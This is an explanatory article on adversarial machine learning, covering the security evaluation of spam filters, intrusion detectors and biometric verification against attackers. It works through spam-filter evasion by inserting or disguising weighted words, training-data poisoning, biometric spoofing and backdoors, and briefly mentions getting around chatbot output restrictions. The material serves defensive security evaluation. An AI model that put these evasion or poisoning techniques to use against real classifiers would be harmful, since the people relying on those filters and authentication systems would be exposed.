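# Adversarial learning as a security framework for classifiers, and its use in biometric authentication

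## Classifiers that face an opponent, and how biometric verification works

Adversarial learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with classifiers whose inputs come partly from people who want them to fail. A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, such as spam and legitimate email. Classical design methods don't account for anyone working against the classifier. But spammers, network intruders and impostors gain from a classifier's mistakes, and they adapt to cause them. A spammer misspells telltale words, an intruder alters network packets, and an impostor holds a photograph up to a camera. Researchers describe attackers by their goals, knowledge and power to change data, and then measure how well a system withstands them. One of the main uses of the method is biometric authentication, which checks who people are by their face, fingerprint or voice, or by behaviour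 such as how they type.

### A spam filter as an example

A simple spam filter starts from a fixed list of words. For each email it records a 1 for every listed word that occurs and a 0 for every one that does not. These values are the features, and nothing else about the message affects the outcome. Each word also has a weight, positive if the word is typical of spam and negative if it is typical of legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words present, together with a constant, to get a score:

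g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + w₀

Here xᵢ is the feature for word i, wᵢ is its weight and w₀ is the constant. The filter sends emails that score below zero to the inbox and all others to the spam folder, so zero is the threshold. Suppose that "prize" has weight 2, "free" 1.5, "meeting" −1.8 and "regards" −1.2, and that the constant is −1. An email that contains "prize" and "free" but neither of the other words scores 2 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.5, so it goes to the spam folder.

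A learning algorithm sets the weights from training data, which are emails that people have already labelled as spam or legitimate. The designer then measures the filter on test data, labelled emails not used in training, because a filter can do well on its training emails simply by fitting their peculiarities. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, built filters of this kind from the earliest 20,000 emails in a public collection of about 75,000, training on the earlier half and testing on the later half. They tried two learning algorithms, each with four word lists of between 1,000 and 20,000 words. The eight filters did about equally well on the test emails, so a designer going by that result could have chosen any of them.

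### The assumption that future data resemble past data

A test result predicts a classifier's future performance only if future email follows the same statistical distribution as the email the designer collected. Under this stationarity assumption, the joint distribution p(X, Y) of an email's features X and its class Y is the same in the collected data, in training and in use. For example, spam stays the same share of all email, and spammers keep using the same words equally often. Cross-validation and bootstrapping, the standard ways of estimating performance, both depend on this assumption. Cross-validation repeatedly splits the collected data into training and test parts, while bootstrapping draws repeated random samples from the data. Both methods reuse the same emails, so neither can measure how the classifier would perform on new kinds of email.

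Even without an attacker, the assumption holds imperfectly, because people write about different things from one year to the next. Unlike this undirected drift, an attacker's changes depend on the classifier and push the data towards inputs it gets wrong. The spammer whose email scored 2.5 can add "meeting" and "regards" at the bottom. The same filter then scores it −0.5, and the email reaches the inbox, still advertising the free prize. Past data cannot show how many spammers will do this or which words they will use, because that depends on what they find out about the filter and on how its designer responds.

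Biggio and colleagues measured how much damage this can do by simulating an attacker who knew all the weights. The attacker could insert or disguise up to a set number of words in each test spam, starting with the words that had the largest weights. After 30 to 50 changes per email, depending on the filter, every spam got through. The test was harsh because few spammers know the weights, and because the experiment altered the recorded features without requiring a readable email. But the ordinary test had not revealed the weakness, and it would not have revealed it to a designer facing a less informed spammer either.

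The usual remedy is to retrain the classifier on the new spam, after which the spammers adapt again. Biggio and colleagues call this a reactive arms race. They argue that designers should simulate likely attacks before deploying a classifier, a practice known as security evaluation.

### One verification, step by step

A biometric system, such as a face reader on an office door, is also a classifier. Its input is a measurement of a person and a claim about who that person is, and its two classes are "the claim is true" and "the claim is false".

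The process begins with enrolment. On an employee's first day, a camera photographs her face, and the system reduces the picture to a compact description and stores it under her name as a reference, called her template. The system may keep the template in a central database, on a card or inside a device.

When she comes back the next morning, she holds up her badge, which supplies the claimed identity and so determines which template the system will use. The camera, or in general the sensor, takes a new picture. Software finds the face in it and may ask for another picture if the quality is poor. The system then extracts features, as it did at enrolment. For a fingerprint, the features are often minutiae, the points where ridges end or split. For a face, they are now usually an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the picture. Jain, Deb and Engelsma (2021), in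 *Biometrics*, write that good features must be very similar for two samples from one person and very different for samples from two people.

A matcher compares the new features with the template and produces a matching score, which measures how similar they are. If the score reaches the acceptance threshold, the door opens.

Face verification needs this threshold because two pictures of the same face are never identical, whereas a typed password either equals the stored one or does not. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives this reason in its authentication guidelines, noting that sensors are noisy and people present themselves differently each time. Developers choose the scale of the score. As NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains, some face recognition programs give scores from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000,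 and neither kind of score is a probability. A score of 0.9 therefore does not mean there is a 90% chance that the two pictures show the same person.

Unlocking a phone works the same way, but without a badge. The owner claims an identity just by looking at the phone, which stores one person's template or a few alternatives.

All this is verification, a one-to-one comparison that confirms or denies a claimed identity. Identification is a one-to-many search in which no identity is claimed, and the system compares the new sample with every stored template to find out whose it is. The search is harder because a stranger has to score low against all the templates. Suppose one in 10,000 comparisons between different people gives a false match. If the comparisons were independent, a stranger searched against 10,000 templates would match at least one with probability 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or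 about 63%. The same arithmetic applies on a smaller scale to a phone that stores several fingerprints. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* puts the chance that a random person's finger unlocks a device at less than 1 in 50,000, rising to as much as 1 in 10,000 when the owner has enrolled five fingers.

### Error rates and the threshold

Verification can go wrong in two ways: the system lets in an impostor or turns away the right person. Each kind of mistake has its own rate:

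- false acceptance rate (FAR) = impostor attempts accepted ÷ all impostor attempts
- false rejection rate (FRR) = genuine attempts rejected ÷ all genuine attempts

Many papers report the genuine acceptance rate (GAR) instead of the FRR. The GAR is the share of genuine attempts that succeed, so GAR = 1 − FRR.

Both rates depend on the threshold. In a toy example, ten genuine attempts score 91, 88, 84, 80, 77, 73, 70, 66, 58 and 47, and ten impostor attempts score 62, 55, 49, 44, 38, 33, 29, 24, 18 and 11. The system accepts any attempt that scores at or above the threshold.

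| Acceptance threshold | Impostors accepted | FAR | Genuine users rejected | FRR | GAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 0 of 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 57 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 1 of 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 65 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 2 of 10 | 20% | 80% |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 65 rejects all the impostors but also two genuine users. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, because one impostor scored 62 and one genuine user scored 47. Only a matcher that separates the two groups' scores more widely could eliminate both.

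At a threshold of 57, FAR and FRR are both 10%. This shared value is the equal error rate (EER), a single number that is useful for comparing matchers. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots GAR against FAR across all thresholds. In the example, it passes through 80% GAR at 0% FAR, 90% at 10% and 100% at 30%. A detection error trade-off plot shows the same information with FRR in place of GAR.

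Another common summary is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen genuine attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen impostor attempt. In the example, the genuine attempt scores higher in 96 of the 100 possible pairs, so the area is 0.96. For their spam filters, Biggio and colleagues used only the part of the curve where the filter blocks at most 10% of legitimate emails, because losing a legitimate email does far more harm than letting a spam email through.

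Few working systems run at the equal error rate. A genuine user who is rejected can try again or type a passcode, whereas a false acceptance may let an impostor into the account, so operators usually choose a strict threshold. NIST requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better and recommends that fewer than 5% of genuine comparisons fail. (The false match rate is measured per comparison, while the FAR is strictly measured per transaction, which may include several tries.) Good face matchers do far better on photographs of cooperative subjects. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports on a round of NIST tests of more than 350 algorithms, in which the algorithm ranked 112th on border-crossing photographs wrongly rejected 1.08% of genuine pairs at a threshold where only one in a million pairs of different people would match.

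### What published error rates assume about impostors

A figure like one in a million would be an impostor's chance of being accepted only if impostors behaved like the people in the test.

A laboratory can measure the FAR without any impostors. Under *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), an industry association's rules for certifying biometric products, volunteers enrol and then verify themselves normally. The laboratory stores their samples and compares each person's samples with other people's templates, counting every such comparison as an impostor attempt. The volunteer is treated as a zero-effort impostor, meaning a person who claims another identity but presents their own unaltered trait, and may not know whose template the laboratory used. The FIDO Alliance notes that the FAR gives no information about how a product would behave under a dedicated attack. It also cites the international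 vocabulary standard for biometrics, which has replaced the term "impostor trials" with "non-mated comparison trials" because such trials do not accurately model a system facing real impostors.

Consumer figures also assume that the impostor makes no effort to imitate the owner. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* gives a probability of less than 1 in 1,000,000 that "a random person in the population" could unlock someone's phone by looking at it. The probability is higher for a twin or a similar-looking sibling, even one who makes no such effort. The 1 in 1,000,000 figure does not measure the chance that someone wearing a mask modelled on the owner's face could unlock the phone.

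*Biometrics systems under spoofing attack* (Hadid, Evans and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the effect of fake traits with invented but realistic scores. At a threshold that rejects about 6% of genuine attempts, the system accepts fewer than 10% of zero-effort impostors. When impostors present fake traits, it accepts more than 60% with the same matcher and threshold. A fake copies the features that the matcher compares, so its scores fall among those of genuine users, and the threshold was set only to separate those users from zero-effort impostors. In *Biometric System Security*, Adler treats the FAR as a measure of resistance to zero-effort attackers and considers more determined attackers separately.

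NIST makes the same distinction in its requirements. Its limit of 1 in 10,000 explicitly applies to zero-effort attempts. For presentation attacks, in which someone shows the sensor a fake or altered trait, NIST says tests should show that fewer than 7% succeed, which is 700 times the first limit. The FAR measures how often strangers match by accident, so it helps a buyer set a threshold but is a poor guide to what a motivated attacker can achieve. Relying on it alone repeats the stationarity assumption, because it treats laboratory volunteers as representative of the people who will later try to get in.

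### Traits that change

Faces age, people put on glasses and lighting changes, so a genuine user's new samples can drift away from an old template. Jain and colleagues report that face matching gets worse with time since enrolment, while fingerprint and iris matching stay stable. Some systems therefore update their templates during use, as Apple does with Face ID after successful unlocks. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012) showed in *Poisoning adaptive biometric systems* that an attacker can exploit these updates.

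## The attacker model: goal, knowledge, capability and strategy

To test a classifier against attacks that have not happened yet, a designer needs a description of the attacker that is precise enough to simulate. Biggio and colleagues assembled one in 2014, drawing on about ten years of earlier work. Most of that work was on spam filters and on intrusion detectors, which monitor network traffic for signs of a break-in.

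### Classification as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described tasks such as spam filtering and fraud detection as a game between two players. One player chooses a classifier. The other, the attacker, can alter malicious items before the classifier sorts them, but cannot alter innocent ones. Alterations have a cost, since a heavily disguised advertisement sells less. The attacker tries to maximise

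U = Σ P(x, y) · [u(C(t(x)), y) − W(x, t(x))]

An item has features x and true class y, and P(x, y) is the probability of an item with those features and that class. The attacker chooses t, a rule that turns each item x into an altered version t(x). C(t(x)) is the class the classifier assigns to the altered item, u is what the attacker gains or loses from that decision, and W is the cost of the changes. The sum runs over all possible items. The designer maximises a similar sum, with gains for correct decisions, losses for mistakes and a cost for each feature the classifier measures.

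The email with "prize" and "free" scored 2.5 on the example filter, which blocks anything at zero or above. Suppose the spammer loses 1 unit of value by adding a word, 3 by disguising "free" and 4 by disguising "prize", because readers may no longer understand a disguised offer. The spammer can get through with the smallest loss by adding "meeting" and "regards", which lowers the score by 3 points and loses 2 units. A spammer who gains 5 units from getting the email delivered will make the change, and one who gains only 1 will send the email as it is. With thousands of words and different losses for changing them, finding the combination with the smallest loss is NP-hard, so an exact search can take impractically long. Dalvi and colleagues approximated that combination as closely as they wanted by rounding the words' contributions to the score and building up the answer from smaller problems.

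A complete solution of the game would be a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that an equilibrium always exists if each alteration either costs one unit or is impossible, but they left the general case open. The number of strategies grows doubly exponentially with the number of features, and both players would need to know the exact probability of every possible item. An equilibrium also assumes that the opponent plays optimally, which Dalvi and colleagues called "highly unrealistic" for this kind of problem.

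In one approach, the designer and the attacker move in turn. The designer trains a classifier on unaltered data, the attacker chooses the best response to it, and the designer then builds a new classifier that accounts for this response. In spam experiments, the new classifier could greatly outperform an ordinary one, although each player was assumed to know the other's costs and gains.

### Classifying attacks

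Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, set out to classify attacks, using three properties:

- Influence is the attacker's power over what the classifier learns. An attacker who can affect the training data can mount a poisoning attack, which they called "causative". An attacker who cannot is left with evasion attacks and with probing the classifier for information, both of which they called "exploratory".
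- The security violation is the kind of harm. In an integrity violation, the attacker gets through. In an availability violation, the classifier shuts out legitimate users or makes so many errors that nobody can use it.
- Specificity runs from targeted attacks, which concern one item or a few, to indiscriminate attacks, in which any success will do.

Four years later Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, illustrated the combinations with attacks on a spam filter.

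| | Integrity violation | Availability violation |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker influences training | A spammer sends harmless emails containing the words of a planned advertisement, so that the filter will later let the advertisement through | An attacker sends spam padded with ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block normal email |
| Attacker does not influence training | A spammer disguises or replaces telltale words | A spammer forges the victim's address as the sender, and the resulting bounces and angry replies bury the victim's real mail |

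Each of these attacks has a targeted and an indiscriminate version, which makes eight classes.

A poisoning attack can be simple. In one example, a spammer who plans to advertise with "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends out "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both messages contain the same words, so a filter that records only which words occur cannot distinguish them. If it learns to classify the harmless message as legitimate, it may also let the advertisement through. The spammer has to make sure that the filter retrains between the two mailings.

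Barreno and colleagues also specified the order of play. The designer first chooses a learning algorithm. The attacker then chooses how to alter the data the classifier will judge and, in a poisoning attack, the training data. After training and testing, the players add up the losses from the classifier's decisions. The attacker can therefore tailor the attack to the algorithm and can also influence the resulting classifier by poisoning the training data.

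In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), Huang, Joseph and colleagues added a third violation, the privacy violation, in which the attacker uses the classifier's responses to infer confidential information.

### Goal

Biggio and colleagues assume that the attacker acts rationally to reach a goal, within the limits of what the attacker knows and can change. They express the goal as an objective function, which gives higher scores to attacks that serve that goal better.

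The formula for the attacker's objective depends on the type of violation and its specificity. For an indiscriminate integrity violation, it can be the share of all malicious samples that the classifier accepts as legitimate. For a targeted one, it can be how far the score of a single spam email falls below the threshold. An attacker who wants to shut people out would maximise the share of legitimate samples that the classifier blocks. A privacy attacker might try to reconstruct one person's fingerprint from a system's answers while submitting as few queries as possible. The objective can also include the attacker's effort, as it does in Dalvi and colleagues' game.

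### Knowledge

Earlier authors had mostly described the attacker's knowledge informally, case by case. Biggio and colleagues go through the classifier's components and state for each one whether the attacker knows it:

1. the training data
2. the set of features
3. the learning algorithm and the form of the decision function, for example a weighted sum
4. the parameters of the decision function, such as the weights and the threshold
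5. the feedback that the classifier gives, such as its decisions on samples that the attacker submits

An attacker with perfect knowledge knows every component, while one with limited knowledge knows only some of them or has estimates. The components overlap, so keeping one secret may achieve little. A spammer who has the weights and the threshold learns nothing more from the training emails. Conversely, Huang and colleagues point out that someone who has the algorithm, the features and the data can reconstruct the trained classifier exactly.

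Huang and colleagues base their view of what an attacker is likely to know on Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. They advise designers to assume that attackers know the learning algorithm. Features are also hard to hide, because many applications use the same ones and attackers can often approximate unusual ones with simpler features. Designers can more reasonably assume that the data are secret, since many organisations protect user data anyway. Even then, a spammer knows which emails he has sent to a filter and roughly which words people use.

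### Capability

The attacker's capability is control over data. Biggio and colleagues break it down into four questions:

1. Can the attacker influence the training data, the test data or both? (In this framework, "test data" includes everything the classifier judges once it is in use.)
2. Can the attacker change the class proportions, for example by raising the share of spam in all email?
3. How many samples of each class can the attacker control, and which ones?
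4. Which features can the attacker change, and by how much?

How an attacker can change a sample depends heavily on the application. The sender of an email can write anything in it, but has no control over the information that mail servers add on the way and cannot fully determine when it arrives. Some features are correlated, so an attacker can't change one without changing another. The changes must also leave the attack working, so a network packet altered to evade a detector must still be able to carry out the intrusion.

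Huang and colleagues distinguish two common patterns of attacker capability. In their insertion model, the attacker adds a limited number of samples but can put anything in them, as a spammer can. In their alteration model, the attacker can change many or all samples, but only to a limited degree. The alteration model fits a detector that measures network traffic hour by hour, because an attacker can add traffic but cannot create extra hours. Outsiders usually control only malicious samples, but insiders may be able to alter legitimate ones too, a threat that Huang and colleagues left for later work.

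### Strategy

The strategy is the best attack that the attacker can carry out. Biggio and colleagues define it in words, and in symbols the definition becomes

â = arg max J(a; k), subject to a ∈ F

A possible attack, a, specifies how the class proportions change, what share of each class the attacker manipulates, and how the features of the manipulated samples change. The attacker's capability determines F, the set of feasible attacks. The objective function J(a; k) measures how well the attacker expects a to work, given their knowledge k. The arg max, â, is the attack in F for which this value is highest.

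Suppose a spammer trying to evade the example filter can change at most two words and wants the lowest possible score. The best choice is to disguise "prize", which has weight 2, and add "meeting", which has weight −1.8. This lowers the score from 2.5 to −1.3. In the game with costs, the best choice for the same email was to add "meeting" and "regards", which gave a score of −0.5. The predicted attack therefore depends on whether the designer thinks spammers want the lowest-cost email that gets through or the one with the lowest score.

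The attack that looks best to an attacker with limited knowledge may fail. Suppose the spammer wrongly believes that adding "invoice", which is not on the filter's list, lowers the score more than adding "meeting". He disguises "prize" and adds "invoice", but the true score is 0.5 and the email goes to the spam folder. The designer should therefore compute the attack from what the attacker knows, but measure its effect on the real classifier.

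Poisoning attacks are harder to compute. Let H be the learning algorithm and Dₐ the training data after attack a. The resulting classifier is fₐ = H(Dₐ), and the attacker wants the attack whose fₐ makes the mistakes that best serve the attacker's goal. Each candidate attack produces a different classifier, so comparing them may require retraining the classifier for each one.

### A model of the data under attack

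Next, the designer needs test data that look as they would under the attack. Biggio and colleagues describe such data with three variables. X is a sample's features, and Y is its true class, either L for legitimate or M for malicious. A records whether the attacker has manipulated the sample, T for true or F for false. The joint distribution is

p(X, Y, A) = p(Y) · p(A | Y) · p(X | Y, A)

The first factor, p(Y), gives the class proportions. The second, p(A | Y), is the probability that the attacker has manipulated a sample of a given class. The third, p(X | Y, A), is the distribution of features in each class, with separate distributions for manipulated and untouched samples.

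Suppose that 60% of email is spam and that spammers disguise half of it. Then p(Y = M) = 0.6 and p(A = T | Y = M) = 0.5, while p(A = T | Y = L) = 0 because nobody has altered the legitimate emails. Out of 1,000 emails, about 400 are legitimate, 300 are ordinary spam and 300 are disguised spam. If the filter catches 95% of the ordinary spam but only 20% of the disguised spam, it catches 57.5% of spam overall, compared with the 95% that a test on old data would have predicted.

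The designer specifies this distribution separately for the training and test data. An evasion attack changes only the test distribution, whereas a poisoning attack changes the training distribution and may also change the test distribution. Biggio and colleagues assume that samples the attacker leaves alone keep their original distribution, so they drop the stationarity assumption only where the attack has an effect. If ordinary drift also matters, the designer can let the distribution of the untouched samples vary over time.

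### The four steps of a security evaluation

A complete evaluation goes as follows:

1. Define the attack scenario: the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and the strategy that follows from them.
2. Translate the scenario into the data model by choosing p(Y), p(A | Y) and p(X | Y, A) for the training data and for the test data.
3. Build the training and test sets.
4. Train the classifier on the one set, test it on the other, and measure its performance in the usual way.

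The third step starts with ordinary data that the designer has already split into training and test parts, for example by cross-validation. If the attack leaves one of the parts alone, the designer uses it unchanged. For the other part, the designer prepares separate pools of untouched legitimate samples, untouched malicious samples and simulated attack samples. Any technique for simulating attacks can supply the last pool, including those that earlier researchers devised for a single application. An algorithm then builds a set of n samples by repeating these operations n times:

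1. Draw a class y at random according to p(Y).
2. Draw a value a, true or false, according to p(A | Y = y).
3. Draw a sample x from p(X | Y = y, A = a) if there is a formula for that distribution. Otherwise pick one at random from the matching pool and leave it in the pool, so that it can come up again.
4. Add x to the set together with its class y.

The algorithm does not store a, so the classifier is not given any information about which samples the attacker has manipulated. If the simulation turns each malicious sample into exactly one attack sample, the attack pool can contain no more distinct samples than the original malicious set, however many times samples are drawn. Some poisoning attacks need a modified procedure because each new attack sample depends on the previous ones.

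The designer repeats the evaluation at increasing attack strengths, for example with one changed word per email, then two, then three. At strength zero, the result matches that of a conventional test. The results at higher strengths let the designer choose between classifiers that perform equally well in a conventional test.

### Proactive security and security by design

Biggio and colleagues recommend a proactive arms race, in which the designer simulates attacks before deployment instead of improving the classifier only after a real attack succeeds. If a simulated attack does serious damage, the designer develops countermeasures to it. These can include using features that are harder to manipulate, removing suspicious training data, and adding simulated attack samples to the training set.

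Biggio and colleagues argue that this slows each round of the arms race, though they don't expect it to end the race. They reason that attackers need more time, skill and resources to find a weakness, so the system stays secure for longer with less supervision. This is plausible, but they did not measure the delay.

They connect proactive testing with security by design, which means building a system to be secure from the start, rather than security by obscurity, which relies on keeping some details secret. Secrecy is difficult for classifiers because every answer reveals something about how they work. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that an attacker who receives a reply such as "Request denied" can probe a system to map which inputs it accepts, and that a few well-chosen probes may be enough if the attacker knows the learning algorithm. They also noted that an intrusion detector shared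 by many organisations learns about new intrusions sooner, but that an attacker who gets a copy can test intrusions on it in advance.

Secrecy can still make attacks harder, and in 2010 Barreno and colleagues listed limiting access to the training data and features among the possible defences. A designer who relies on a secret should also test what happens when an attacker learns it.

### How well the assumptions hold

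Biggio and colleagues assume a rational attacker, whereas Dalvi and colleagues consider optimal play unrealistic. The disagreement matters little when evaluating a finished classifier, because a clumsy attacker does no more damage than a skilful one with the same goal and powers. Assuming a skilful attacker is therefore the cautious choice.

The accuracy of the attacker model matters more when the designer builds a defence around the predicted attack, because real attackers may do something else, and standard game theory offers no guidance against an opponent who plays badly. The designer may also assume the wrong goal. Barreno and colleagues mention an unscrupulous merchant who wants an intrusion detector to block customers from reaching a competitor's web store. A designer who counted only the intrusions that got through would miss this attack.

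The best attack can also be hard to compute. If a filter adds up word weights and the only limit is on the number of changes, the designer can find the best attack by changing the words with the largest weights first. For more complicated classifiers, the designer may find a good attack but not the best one. The measured damage is then less than an optimal attacker could cause, even if the designer assumed that the attacker had extensive knowledge and capabilities.

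Researchers also differ in how much weight they give to the worst case. Barreno and colleagues would rather overestimate attackers than underestimate them, which they describe as common practice in computer security. In NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) concede that perfect knowledge is a very strong assumption, but recommend it for testing how vulnerable a system is and how well defences work. Huang and colleagues warn that a model may be too pessimistic if it gives the attacker unrealistic knowledge.

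A worst-case test is most informative when the classifier passes, because weaker attackers with the same goal should then fail too. If the classifier fails, the designer still does not know how it would perform against likely attackers. Overreacting to such a failure can also do harm because, as Barreno and colleagues point out, changes that make an algorithm more robust in the worst case generally make it less effective on average. It therefore makes sense to vary the attacker's strength and knowledge and report the results for every level tested. All eight spam filters that Biggio and colleagues tested eventually failed completely, so the worst-case result alone could not have helped anyone choose between them.

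The assumption that a designer can list the relevant attacks is the hardest to defend. Biggio and colleagues accept that nobody can predict how many attacks, or what kinds, a classifier will face, and they present their method as a "what-if" analysis. The categories help a designer to search systematically, but a test can still miss an attack that fits one of them. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues suggested that someone might slow down a spam filter by sending many emails with images, which take longer to analyse than text. Researchers have since developed attacks of this type against neural networks, and Vassilev and colleagues list them as "energy-latency attacks". These attacks violate availability without causing any wrong decisions, so a test that measures only classification errors will not detect them.

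Vassilev has also proved that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt, according to EIN Presswire's *NIST Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model*. The proof concerns the rules that limit what generative systems produce and does not automatically apply to a classifier with a fixed list of features. Even so, a good result for such a classifier covers only the attacks that the designer simulated.

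### Simulation compared with mathematical analysis

Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the data, so a filter that withstands an attack on one collection of emails may fail on another. They also acknowledge that because their framework is general, it gives only high-level guidance on how to simulate an attack. Someone who knows the application has to decide, for example, how many words a spammer can disguise before customers stop understanding the offer.

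A mathematical analysis can avoid the dependence on data. Barreno and colleagues cite a result that Kearns and Li proved in 1993 about learning from partly corrupted examples. Suppose an algorithm should, with high probability, learn a classifier that errs on at most a share ε of new samples. An attacker who has complete control over a share β of the training examples can in general prevent this if

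β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

For a target error of 5%, the bound is 0.05 / 1.05, or about 4.8% of the training data. No simulation could establish such a general result. But the bound applies only to learning problems that fit the theory, and a designer cannot use it to work out how much damage a particular spammer could do to a particular filter.

Game theory has a similar drawback. Dalvi and colleagues could calculate the attacker's best reply because they had put a number on every cost and gain. Biggio and colleagues object that analytical methods need a full model of the problem and of the attacker's behaviour, which may be very difficult to develop for real applications. According to Vassilev and colleagues, widely used learning algorithms still lack the kind of security proofs that cryptographers can give for some of their methods, and most defences rest on evidence that they seem to work. Simulation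 is therefore the practical choice for most designers, though analytical results are useful where their assumptions fit.

### The categories in NIST's taxonomy

The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy deals with classifiers under the heading "predictive AI" and keeps most of the older categories, with some changes.

| Biggio and colleagues, 2014 | Vassilev and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Influence on training data, test data or both | Stage of the attack: training or deployment |
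| Integrity, availability or privacy violation | The same three |
| Targeted or indiscriminate | No separate dimension, but "targeted poisoning" is a class of attack |
| Knowledge of five components | White-box (full), gray-box (partial) or black-box (minimal or none) |
| Feedback from the classifier, as part of knowledge | Query access, as a capability |
| Control over training and test data | The same, plus control over the model or its source code, and limits on control over labels |
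| Optimal strategy and data model | Not among the dimensions |

A privacy attack may now target the model's parameters as well as the data used to build it. The term "white-box" now also includes attackers who know which defences are in place, which the list of five components omits. The taxonomy also has a class for backdoor attacks, in which attackers plant a pattern in some training samples and later add the same pattern to the samples they want the classifier to get wrong. Such an attack usually requires control over both training and test data, so it is a poisoning attack with an extra step when the classifier makes its decision.

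The biggest addition is the attacker who changes the classifier without manipulating its data. An attacker who controls the model can alter its parameters directly, and one who controls the source code can tamper with the learning program or a library it uses. Biggio and colleagues' data model cannot represent either attack because it describes only how samples change. A designer who buys a trained model from a supplier would have to consider these attacks separately.

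For generative systems, such as chatbots, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth type of violation, in which someone gets around the restrictions on harmful output. They renamed this category from "abuse" to "misuse" in 2025, according to SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*. NIST has since drafted a Cyber AI Profile, which adds AI priorities to its general cybersecurity framework. The draft does not replace any existing framework, according to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*.

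## The model applied to spam filters and intrusion detectors

Biggio and colleagues applied their framework to an evasion attack on a spam filter and a poisoning attack on a network intrusion detector. In both cases the designer has to choose between versions of a classifier that perform about equally well in a conventional test.

### Evading a spam filter

The filter adds up the weights of the listed words in an email and blocks anything that scores zero or more. The attack scenario is as follows:

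- Goal: to get as much spam as possible classified as legitimate, which is an indiscriminate integrity violation.
- Knowledge: perfect. The attacker knows the word list, the weights and the threshold.
- Capability: the attacker can alter every spam email but no legitimate ones, and has no influence on the training data or on the share of spam in all email. In each email the attacker can insert or disguise any words, up to a maximum of n_max.
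- Strategy: to make the changes that lower each email's score the most.

In symbols, the attacker turns an email x into

A(x) = arg min Σ wᵢx′ᵢ, subject to Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ n_max

where x′ is the altered email and the second sum counts the changed words.

Every change counts the same in this model, so the attacker's best plan is to make the useful changes in order of absolute weight, largest first. Only disguising a word with a positive weight or inserting a missing word with a negative weight helps the attacker. Either change lowers the score by the absolute value of the word's weight, and because the score is a sum, these reductions add up. If a plan includes a change worth 1.5 and omits one worth 1.8, swapping them lowers the score by another 0.3. This kind of problem is NP-hard in Dalvi and colleagues' game, where some words are harder to change than others.

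Suppose the example filter has a fifth word, "click", with weight 0.6. The email with "prize" and "free" still scores 2.5, and the attack proceeds like this:

| Changes so far | Word | Weight | Action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | | 2.5 |
| 1 | prize | 2.0 | disguise | 0.5 |
| 2 | meeting | −1.8 | insert | −1.3 |
| 3 | free | 1.5 | disguise | −2.8 |
| 4 | regards | −1.2 | insert | −4.0 |

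The email does not contain "click", so the attacker has nothing to disguise, and the lowest score the email can reach is −4.0. Two changes are enough to get it into the inbox. The other two would keep it there even if the designer set a stricter threshold.

### The results on TREC 2007

Biggio and colleagues attacked eight spam filters built from TREC 2007, a public email collection. Each filter combined one of two learning algorithms, a linear support vector machine (SVM) or logistic regression, with one of four word lists. Both algorithms produce weighted sums. The SVM finds the weights that separate spam from legitimate email by the widest margin, while logistic regression fits the weights so that the score translates into a probability of spam. The lists held the 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 most informative words in the 10,000 training emails.

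The measure is the area under the part of the ROC curve where the filter blocks at most 10% of legitimate emails. A perfect filter scores 0.1, and a filter that scores zero catches no spam even at a threshold that blocks 10% of legitimate emails.

The filters scored almost the same without an attack, but their scores fell towards zero at very different rates as n_max grew. Logistic regression with 20,000 words did clearly better than the others at every attack strength. It is the best choice for a designer who expects this attack, since it is no less accurate on ordinary email. The ranking might differ on other emails or against attackers who know less.

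### Why evenly spread weights help

Biggio and colleagues do not explain why this filter lasted longest, but the likely reason is that its weights were more evenly spread. With k changes, an attacker can lower the score by at most k times the largest absolute weight. If an email scores 2.5 and the largest weight is 2, two changes may be enough. If no weight exceeds 0.25, the attacker needs at least eleven, because ten can lower the score only to zero. A longer word list lets the learning algorithm spread the evidence over more words but does not guarantee that it will. The SVM had the same 20,000 words and did worse.

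Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, measure evenness as

E = (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) / (n · max |wᵢ|)

E is 1 if all weights have the same absolute value and 1/n if only one is nonzero. For the five-word filter, it is 7.1 / (5 × 2) = 0.71. Dividing by the largest weight is necessary because multiplying all the weights and the constant by ten would not change any of the filter's decisions.

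Whether even weights are the right defence depends on how the attacker changes the data. Training an SVM to withstand worst-case disturbances of its data is, under mild conditions, equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the weights, and the type of disturbance determines the penalty. Against an attacker who wants to change as few words as possible, the right penalty is on the largest weight, which pushes many weights towards the same maximum. Against an attacker who changes every pixel of an image slightly, the right penalty is the one a standard SVM already uses. In a spam test with 200 words from TREC 2007, the SVM with the penalty on the largest weight lost performance most slowly. However, such a filter uses nearly all its features, which makes it slower and harder to interpret than one with many zero weights.

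*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) reports a similar result for 1,000 words from the same collection. The classifiers performed about equally well without an attack, but under attack only the two with more uniform weights showed improved security.
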